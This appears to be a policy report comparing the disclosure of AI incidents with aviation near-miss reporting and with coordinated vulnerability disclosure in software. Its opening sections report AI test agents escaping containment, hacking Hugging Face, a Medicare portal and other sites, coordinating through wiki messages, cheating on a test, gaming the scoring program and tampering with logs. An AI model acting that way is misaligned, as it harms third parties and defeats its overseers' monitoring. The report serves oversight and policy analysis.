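*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) is the source for most of the publication dates. OpenAI was not the first to publish in any of its three cases. Anthropic appears to have published first in all five of its cases, but it started looking for break-ins only after the Hugging Face break-in. Google confirmed its case when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

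### Detecting, notifying and publishing

An incident can stay out of public view for a long time because the developer did not notice what its model did, noticed but did not tell the people affected, or told them but not the public. Two of the cases are documented well enough to measure the delay in days.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to detection by OpenAI | 8 days | At most 54 days |
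| From detection to notifying the affected party | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| From notification to publication | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total | 10 days | 97 days |

The count for Hugging Face runs from 11 July, when agents first extracted information from its production systems, to 21 July, when OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that an alert on 19 July led its staff to agents that had escaped from a test. The next day the staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and called Hugging Face.

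Counting the detection time as eight days is generous to OpenAI, because its staff had seen parts of the same behaviour well before the breach. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI took the server offline, and the tests resumed two days later.

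OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems came 46 days after the first of these episodes. OpenAI's monitoring had detected several near misses, but the company lacked a way to bring them to someone who would see the connection.

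The Medicare case began when an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. The agent retrieved files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article from ACS, an Australian association of computing professionals, reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

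Press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the gap between the break-in and the email at 84 days. That figure uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. If both dates are taken from the same country, the gap is 83 days. More importantly, OpenAI was unaware of what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period.

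Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published what it called preliminary findings a day after it made the connection. Hugging Face had by then disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to the police, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed anything. The two cases are consistent with OpenAI moving faster when a victim has already gone public, but they cannot prove it.

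The agency that received OpenAI's email was also slow. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard about it on 19 September, the institute after someone from the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved it. A legal deadline for notification would have made OpenAI send the email sooner, but it would still have gone to the same inbox unless the law also specified where to send it.

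One of Anthropic's models carried out a break-in in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Reporting deadlines such as California's run from discovery, so a deadline would not have required Anthropic to report the break-in before then. In the Google case at least 110 days passed between the event and publication, and in the Philadelphia case 83. Without the dates on which the companies found out, nobody can say how much of that time passed before they knew.

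### What publication added

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. When OpenAI's staff found the passwords on 20 July, they already knew that Hugging Face was investigating an attack, and the two companies soon established that they were investigating the same one. OpenAI would probably have called about the passwords anyway, but Hugging Face's notice gave it a reason to suspect something much worse than a leak.

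Publication also prompted other developers to search their records. After the breach became known, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. According to *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the company had overlooked a set of sessions that included the January break-in. Anthropic had held evidence of all four break-ins in its own files but had not known to look for it.

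On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. Irregular, a startup that evaluates models for several developers, ran the test and said the episode involved the same problem in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI has described another case at Irregular, in which a misconfiguration gave a model internet access, and Google's three break-ins in May also happened in tests that Irregular ran. Once all the developers had published, readers could see that incidents at four of the largest AI companies involved the same contractor. Each developer could have notified its own victims and fixed its own arrangements without anyone outside learning this.

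The fullest outside check on any of these cases was an investigation of the Hugging Face breach by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, and at 91 pages was more than twice as long.

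The two accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models had gone to extreme lengths to get the test's solutions, and its August report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding answers online. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood scientist, wrote in his summary of the outside investigation that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. If he is right, hiding the answers more securely would not have been enough to prevent a repeat. The attempts to hide the cheating also bear on whether the agents deceived their developer, which is decisive under California's definition of a critical safety incident.

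OpenAI set the terms of this investigation. It asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although the version on Redwood Research's site (2026) lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when agents first exchanged messages, and 19 July, when they gained extensive control of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The public knows about those episodes only from OpenAI's account. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, so readers have to rely on the investigators' word for this rather than OpenAI's.

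According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a proper investigation would have independent researchers establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address those causes, which could take weeks or months. A narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner. When Anthropic engaged METR to examine its own incidents, it offered wider terms than OpenAI had, promising access to transcripts from outside the periods in question and permission for employees to share confidential information. METR's criticisms may have influenced these terms, but a promise of access does not guarantee that investigators will be able to publish what they find.

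### Cases that outsiders found

In the German wiki case, outside researchers discovered that agents had been leaving messages for one another on the site's pages. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that the company had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed its role only after the story was public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

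OpenAI attributed its silence to how it had classified the case. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has an established response process, and disclosed it the next day. It regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment, or behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, and it had already described misalignment in its research publications. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying that this changed in 2026, when misalignment began to affect the real world in new ways. The distinction may have been sincere, but it meant that nobody told the wiki's moderators whose software they were fighting.

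On 16 September, under pressure from the wiki story, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to press coverage cited in an email among the Australian documents, the deadline is six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which Tom's Hardware mentions only an intention to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The firm deadlines therefore apply to the cases in which outsiders have the least at stake, though there are sound security reasons for taking longer when someone else's systems are at risk. The Medicare break-in was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

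Researchers at Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, kept finding more incidents. On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, and that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day Transluce reported that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried, and failed, to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Three days later Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada in May and June, which it could not confidently attribute to OpenAI. Outsiders can see the traces an agent leaves on a website, but usually only the company that ran the agent can identify it and explain why it was there.

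The Epoch AI case shows how useful it is to have accounts from both the organisation that caused an incident and the one affected by it. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was studying how agents behave when a task is impossible and their instructions forbid them to give up. It told agents to obtain the official answers to non-existent problems in a mathematics test that belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing Epoch's live website. Epoch noticed, set up a decoy and a message line for the agents, and logged 36,411 requests to the decoy in three hours. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of the two organisations' accounts, notes that Epoch could not verify which model was responsible. Trajectory Labs identified it as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Readers can use Epoch's logs to gauge the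 activity without relying on Trajectory Labs' account.

Publication also exposed the Australian government to questions. Before the break-in became public, officials rated its impact as low, and a briefing prepared for ministers stated that it had no regulatory implications. On 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it and expressed "extreme concern". KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not spotted the intrusion. Publicity does not explain all of this change, since the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, had asked Services Australia for an urgent formal meeting a week before the announcement. But after the announcement she conceded that the agency could manage its inbox better. A senator's request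 brought out the emails showing how long the news took to travel through the government.

### What private notice achieved

Some of the most useful exchanges had to be private. To work out whether they were investigating the same attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen passwords, the name of an OpenAI server and an account that the agents had used to store files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. Publishing the list would have made it available to other attackers.

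On 6 July, the day after OpenAI took its compromised server offline, it privately reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Other organisations use the same product, and a public description would have shown attackers how to break into their servers before JFrog had a fix. The two companies later worked together to reproduce the flaws the agents had found and to check the repairs.

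OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software within a day, but was silent elsewhere. Security staff routinely report software flaws to vendors, but there was no comparable routine for reporting that agents were collaborating to escape their tests. In May, agents had already used Hugging Face customers' passwords, which they found exposed on the internet, and created a repository on the company's site. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI knew at the time. If OpenAI had known and warned Hugging Face, the company would have had more than a month to prepare.

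Private notice gave Services Australia time to take the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, nine days before the announcement. OpenAI's email identified the affected page and explained that a visitor could make the server carry out instructions without a password, so publishing it on 10 September would have invited others to try. That risk is a good reason to delay publication after notification, at least until the portal closed, but not to delay notification itself. Until the agency was notified, the flaw remained open to anyone who found it, and the only people who could repair it did not know about it.

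A written notice was also not enough by itself. Gallagher said that the government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. At a briefing, officials can ask the engineers who investigated the agent follow-up questions about a particular server's logs, which they can't do with a public statement.

Once the two sides were talking, the recipient also had a reason to keep the matter quiet. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might publish under its new framework. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask the company to agree that neither side would release anything without the other's consent. His team was still checking its logs, so there was a legitimate reason to wait. But such an agreement has no natural end, and it would have let either the developer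 or an embarrassed agency block publication. The documents up to 19 September do not show whether OpenAI agreed, and Albanese announced the breach six days after the exchange.

### The incidents nobody published

Any conclusion from these cases has to allow for the ones that stayed private. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a notice in which OpenAI said it had informed dozens of third parties whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services the models had harmed. OpenAI published only anonymised summaries of what the models did. According to thezvi, it was letting those third parties decide whether to disclose more. This respects their wishes, but the public may never be able to connect a summary with an event. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. Many of these may be trivial,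 but outsiders cannot check.

The published cases are unlikely to be typical. Most of them involved computers that didn't belong to the developer, where a victim or a researcher could find traces. Outsiders such as Transluce or a wiki moderator could not have discovered an incident that stayed inside a developer's own systems. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than the average for all incidents, because the table omits incidents that are still secret, and their delays are still growing.

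Successful private notices are missing too. If a developer phoned a company within hours, the company fixed the problem, and neither mentioned it again, the case would not appear in any timeline. The Medicare email is the best-documented private notice of the year largely because it went badly enough for a prime minister to complain. It is an example of what can go wrong when a developer chooses when and where to send a notice, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

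## Aviation: protected reports and public lessons

American aviation collects reports of near misses confidentially and investigates accidents publicly. The confidential system grew out of a crash in the 1970s, when an airliner hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators discovered that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this airline quickly warned its own crews, but that other airlines did not hear about the near miss.

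The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports itself in April 1975. Its original form promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. Within months the agency decided that people would say more if someone else received the reports, and it signed an agreement with NASA that August. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes NASA's role as a buffer between people who report lapses and those who police aviation.

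### How a report passes through NASA

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* He was flying near the restricted airspace around a busy airport when another radio call drowned out part of the controller's message. He thought he had clearance to enter, but the controller had told him to remain clear, and he briefly clipped a corner of the zone. The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could mishear the same words with an airliner close by.

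Accascina reported the mistake to NASA. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers can also file reports, as can anyone who sees something go wrong. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure and current rules.

NASA's analysts first check whether a report describes a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard. The analysts are active or retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline while they work on the system. They can contact the reporter for more information, using the details on a strip attached to the form.

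NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It deletes company names and anything that could identify the reporter or other people named in the account, according to a NASA presentation (2021). Finally, it destroys the original report, as the flight-training site Boldmethod explains. The reporter's strip is then the only proof of who filed.

NASA removes identifying details from the reports before sending urgent warnings to the FAA and other interested parties. It also puts de-identified accounts in a database and publishes a bulletin called CALLBACK, both open to everyone. Linda Connell, then director of the reporting system, credited its reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. She told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that NASA had handled a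 million reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality. By 2017 the total had passed 1.3 million, according to NASA (2017).

The FAA still pays for most of this work and has a seat on the advisory committee. NASA funds the director's post, and NASA (2016) presents this as a way to protect the system's independence.

### Confidentiality and immunity

NASA keeps the reporter's name from the FAA, and the FAA agrees not to use the report in enforcement. Separately, the FAA may waive the penalty for a violation it learns about from another source.

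| What the report describes | Does the FAA learn who filed it? | Can the FAA use the report to punish? | Can the reporter get a waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard or near miss in which nobody broke a rule | No | No | None needed |
| An accidental violation | No | No | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No | No |
| An accident | Yes | Yes | No |
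| A crime | Yes | Yes | No |

If a controller had seen Accascina enter the airspace, the FAA could have opened a case without seeing his report. He could then have produced the stamped strip to show that he had filed one. The FAA could still have found that he broke the rules, but it would not have fined him or suspended his licence. It reasons that someone who reports a mistake has a constructive attitude and is less likely to repeat it.

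To qualify for the waiver, a pilot must have filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day she knew or should have known about it. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and the event must not reveal that she is unfit or unqualified to fly. The waiver is therefore most useful to a careful pilot who makes an honest mistake and thinks someone may have noticed it.

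The promise not to use reports in enforcement also appears in a federal regulation. The waiver is based on the circular and FAA policy, and the circular states that it does not have the force of law.

### Accidents stay public

Filing a report with NASA does not replace other required reports. Pilots and operators must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes the results. According to AI Analytics, a website about public data, the board's public database has records of more than 90,000 accidents and incidents going back to 1962. A pilot who reported a crash to NASA instead would gain no protection, because NASA would pass the report to the board and the FAA with her name on it.

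Under this arrangement, more serious events are disclosed more publicly. California's AI law has no comparable provision, and would exempt even a report of mass deaths from public-records requests.

American rules also protect some reports that do reach the regulator. Many airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees volunteer information about possible precursors to accidents. Under Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA can designate a category of voluntarily submitted information as protected from public disclosure. It protected information from these programmes in September 2003, a year after publishing a proposal and inviting comments, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003). People outside the FAA could therefore debate the protection before the FAA granted it, even though they cannot read the reports.

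### Europe's duty to report

NASA's system depends on voluntary reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes reporting compulsory for many of the same people and protects them when they comply. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers, designers and ground handlers must report any event on a set list that may pose a significant risk, including near collisions and structural defects. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. They can report anything else through a voluntary system, which every organisation must also provide.

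The regulation protects reporters through a "just culture". Front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but this protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The authorities should not normally bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can provide otherwise and injured parties can still sue. Anyone who intentionally fails to report an event they had a duty to report loses the protection.

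Europe's regulators and accident investigators share the reports through a central repository. National authorities must send it initial notifications within 30 days of registering them, according to guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The guidance also describes a mechanism for cases that an organisation has failed to address, so regulators other than an airline's own can also notice a neglected hazard.

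The public receives only aggregated information about trends, while companies and other bodies that can help improve safety may request more detailed, anonymised data. The regulation's preamble rules out using the exchange to benchmark safety performance. Under the previous law, some countries had withheld data because they feared that others would use it to compare airlines for marketing. The restriction may give regulators better information, but it also prevents passengers from using the reports to choose a safer airline.

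### Did reporting make flying safer?

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) tried to measure the regulation's effect. Its contractor used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast what would have happened without the regulation, allowing for changes such as growing air traffic, and compared the forecast with what happened up to 2019. Organisations reported more events than the forecast predicted in every part of aviation that the regulation covers, and the reports were about 10% more complete.

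This is fairly good evidence that people can be required to report and still be candid, at least when the law protects them. It also weakens the Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping the reporting of AI near misses voluntary, since Europe made it compulsory to report the more serious aviation near misses and received more reports.

The Commission could not determine whether the regulation had reduced accidents and deaths, which was the evaluation's main question. It said more reporting may have helped, but that this was "impossible to conclude with certainty". The regulation took effect across the EU at the same time, so there was no similar group of member states without it for comparison. Fatal accidents were also already rare, and their rate had been fairly constant for a decade.

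A count of reports cannot show whether an airline has become safer, because it depends on both the number of hazards and people's willingness to report them. Suppose an airline's crews have 1,000 near misses in a year and report 200 of them, then file 320 reports the next year. They may have had only 800 near misses that year and reported 40% of them, in which case the airline became safer and its staff more open. Or they may have had 1,600 and still reported a fifth, in which case the airline became much more dangerous.

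The incentives also affect which events people report. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace has a personal reason to file with NASA, while a mechanic who notices a confusing manual may not bother. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots, found that the frequency of reports depended on the type of error. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce when a pilot had made a poor decision. The study concluded that confidential reporting helps airlines learn, but even a large collection of reports can misrepresent how common each kind of mistake is.

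*The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* surveyed 539 pilots based in Europe and compared their answers with an earlier study of pilots based in Australia. In Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, against 57% in Australia. Even with stronger legal protection, a third of the European pilots admitted that they had failed to report safety information or had under-reported it, compared with 53% of the Australians. Europe's legal protection may explain the difference, but so might differences between the airlines or between the pilots who chose to respond.

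Legal protection also has to work in practice. The Commission found that 11 member states had failed to designate a body to enforce the just-culture rules, and it began infringement proceedings. In small organisations, readers could sometimes work out who was involved from the circumstances, even after the names had been removed. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) adds that voluntary reporting depends on people believing it will produce a meaningful response.

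### Southwest Airlines and the voluntary disclosure programme

The FAA also invites companies to report their own violations. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline can avoid a penalty if it reports a violation and develops a comprehensive solution. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes the aim as persuading companies to admit violations before inspectors find them. The programme, which failed badly in 2007, is a closer parallel than NASA's system to an AI developer reporting to a government.

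After an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed some of these inspections, and it told its principal FAA maintenance inspector the next day. The rules required the airline to ground the affected aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead, he encouraged Southwest to make a formal voluntary disclosure, which the FAA accepted on 19 March.

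The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) found that Southwest kept flying 46 uninspected aircraft for eight days after first telling the FAA about the missed inspections. In those eight days, the aircraft made 1,451 flights and carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. Including the period before Southwest noticed the problem, aircraft had flown in breach of the inspection order for up to nine months, carrying about 6 million passengers. When the airline inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

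Southwest had said in its formal disclosure that it was complying with the order, which should have meant that every affected aircraft was inspected or grounded. Several had kept flying uninspected, even though they stopped more than once at airports where mechanics could have inspected them.

The private report gave the regulator the information it needed to protect passengers, but the inspector failed to act on it. He could accept and close disclosures without a manager's review. His contact at Southwest was a former FAA inspector who used to report to him and had moved to the airline within two weeks. The former inspector managed both Southwest's compliance with safety orders and its voluntary disclosures.

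The programme required a lasting solution before the FAA could waive a penalty, but the FAA kept accepting disclosures without checking for one. Southwest violated four safety orders eight times between December 2006 and the inspector general's review. Each new disclosure should have raised doubts about the last repair, but the FAA let the airline keep reporting similar failures. NASA's system at least denies a waiver to someone with a recent violation on record.

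Two other FAA inspectors exposed the case. One had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance since 2003. After he spoke up about the case, the FAA removed him from oversight for five months while it investigated an anonymous complaint against him, which was never substantiated. The FAA had found in its own reviews by April 2007 that the principal inspector was complicit, but it took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. In February 2008 the chairman of a House committee asked the inspector general to investigate, and the FAA later proposed to fine the airline more than $10 million.

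The inspector general asked for a second official to review each voluntary disclosure, for inspectors to check that airlines had fixed the underlying cause, and for a two-year ban on former inspectors representing an airline they had overseen. He did not recommend abolishing voluntary disclosure. The FAA agreed to all three measures but not to rotating supervisory inspectors, because it thought moving their families would be impractical and expensive. It only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns, and offered a new internal process instead. The inspector general called this response "unacceptable".

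A 2020 inspector general's audit again found that the FAA had not overseen Southwest effectively, according to a document published by the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures. A later internal review blamed mismanagement that had persisted despite changes of managers and staff. In Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*, Southwest called any suggestion that it would tolerate lower standards "absolutely unfounded".

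### Individual and corporate reporters

People who cite aviation as a model for AI usually mean NASA's reporting system, which takes reports from individuals. If the FAA waives a penalty for a pilot, it can still act against her airline, and she has an obvious interest in avoiding a crash. A waiver for an AI developer would cover the organisation that chose the tests, decided how to contain them and profits from the model.

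The FAA's conditions are also hard to apply to a company. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but it decided to resume testing two days after taking a compromised server offline. Someone would have to determine whether the breach was an accident or resulted from a deliberate choice. A rule that denied a waiver after any violation in the past five years might leave a large developer permanently ineligible.

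AI engineers could have their own reporting channel, separate from any programme for companies. An engineer who saw the nine log-ins could describe them to a neutral body, which could look for the same behaviour in accounts from other developers. But a regulator's waiver would do little to protect her, because she has no licence to lose. She is more likely to fear her employer, so her protection would have to bind the company, as California's whistleblower rules do for some staff. Removing her name might not hide her identity if only five people had seen the test. The Commission found the same difficulty in small aviation organisations.

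Those rules steer employees towards the Attorney General, who can sue their employer, whereas pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. But the rules also cover reports to federal authorities, so a federal agency without enforcement powers could take on NASA's role for AI.

### Radar, wreckage and logs

Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, objected that controllers and military radar operators can see aircraft without waiting for a report. An AI regulator that relies on developers to volunteer evidence lacks that leverage. Accascina replied that even a basic common record would be better than none, which is true but does not answer the objection.

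The objection is strengthened by the fact that the waiver's value depends on independent detection. A pilot wants a waiver because the FAA may already know what she did. A developer that is confident nobody else can see its logs can avoid a penalty more reliably by saying nothing.

But radar cannot show that a pilot misheard a word, and it did not reveal the cracks in Southwest's aircraft. Much of what aviation reports reveal is as invisible to outsiders as an AI developer's test logs. Some AI incidents also come to light without a report from the developer. Hugging Face detected its own attackers, and researchers found agents' messages on a German wiki. Outsiders are least likely to detect events that stay inside a developer's systems. For those events, the nearest equivalent to a flight recorder would be a log that the developer must keep and cannot secretly edit.

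The EU's AI Act provides a limited version of this for high-risk AI systems, but its logging rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months but does not specify what to record about an agent's use of tools or changes to its memory. Six months may also be too short. Anthropic did not discover its model's January break-in until August, and by then a company that kept logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

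Companies that supply computing power could also keep records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for them to act as record-keepers and verifiers, including while customers are running a finished model. This would give investigators a source outside the developer, but monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy, and the records would not cover models that people run on their own hardware. They would also add little independence where a developer, such as Google, owns the data centres.

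### Who could play NASA's part

The FAA could use NASA as a neutral recipient for reports because NASA was a public agency that understood aircraft and did not police pilots. AI has no agreed equivalent. The Linux Foundation's proposed exchange for AI findings would admit governments only as observers, and Accascina wants public-interest institutions such as the OECD to help define its categories and distribute its lessons. He would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved could not approve alone.

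The United States has possible candidates to receive confidential AI safety reports. NIST's specialist AI centre already invites voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses, and NIST does not police developers. According to AOPA, pilots were sceptical of NASA's reporting system at first, so a new recipient would not need everyone's trust from the start.

The FAA's waiver of penalties would be harder to reproduce for AI. The waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA enforces the rules they are most likely to break. An AI developer may have to answer to state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission for the same incident, and none of them can waive the others' penalties.

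## Software security: private notice with a publication deadline

Aviation's reporting systems mostly protect people who admit their own mistakes. In software security, the person reporting a flaw is often an outsider who found it in someone else's product and can publish it if the company does nothing. In the usual procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder privately tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) about the flaw. The vendor then has a fixed period to repair it, after which the finder publishes the details whether or not a repair exists.

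### From private report to public notice

A finder who makes no progress with a vendor can turn to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. If CERT/CC takes the case, it forwards the report to the affected vendors as soon as it practically can and names the finder unless she asks it not to. It keeps the flaw secret temporarily, whereas NASA publishes a pilot's account but withholds her identity.

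Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if no vendor has a patch (an update that repairs the flaw). Before then, it helps cooperative vendors develop and test a patch. Where possible, downstream vendors, which build the faulty code into their own products, also receive the patch privately. If a vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors itself, sends a reminder and publishes anyway. A vendor that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment can have its statement included in the public notice.

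The 45-day period is a default. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It may also decide not to publish. It considers 45 days tough enough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. It tells people who would rather wait for a patch that finders who see no responsible route to publication often post the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act.

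### Why the finder's power to publish matters

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, adopted publication deadlines because vendors were often slow to fix flaws without them. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

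The team then gave vendors 90 days. By 29 July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under this deadline and published 95 of them before users had a patch. In February 2015 it began allowing up to 14 extra days for patches that were nearly ready. From then on vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238, about one in eight of all fixes, in the extra 14 days. This suggests that many vendors time their work to meet the deadline.

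These are Project Zero's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors taking longer to fix flaws that other people reported.

The power to publish also discourages vendors from denying that a problem exists. If a vendor says it will not issue a patch, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and makes the details public without waiting for the embargo to end.

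### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report about a week after sending it to the vendor. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explained that the announcement names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but contains no technical details. For example, Google Project Zero's list shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the 90-day deadline expires on 28 January 2027.

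The purpose was to help downstream vendors. A chip maker may finish a patch months before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers, and the phone makers may not know to ask for it. Willis admitted that the announcements could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream vendors, but said that such vendors now accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

The list also helps with accountability, because anyone can see when a vendor learned of a flaw and whether Project Zero kept to its own deadline. California's SB 53 creates no such list for AI incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has filed a particular report or whether the state has dealt with it.

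### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero changed its main policy, which had given users an extra 30 days to install a patch before the team published the details, provided the vendor had produced the patch within 90 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team will now publish 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, and will shorten that period in two stages. Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set shorter deadlines for the flaws that the company's models find in other people's software.

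| Who publishes | Days from report to publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7, under Google's general policy |
| Anthropic | 90; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others | 7 |

Both organisations' main reason is that an embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI models have made it more likely that someone else will find it too. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately from the patch that repairs it, so withholding details while users install the update achieves little. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

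Anthropic gives vendors less time for the most severe flaws. Project Zero uses a single deadline because, Silvanovich argues, severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw.

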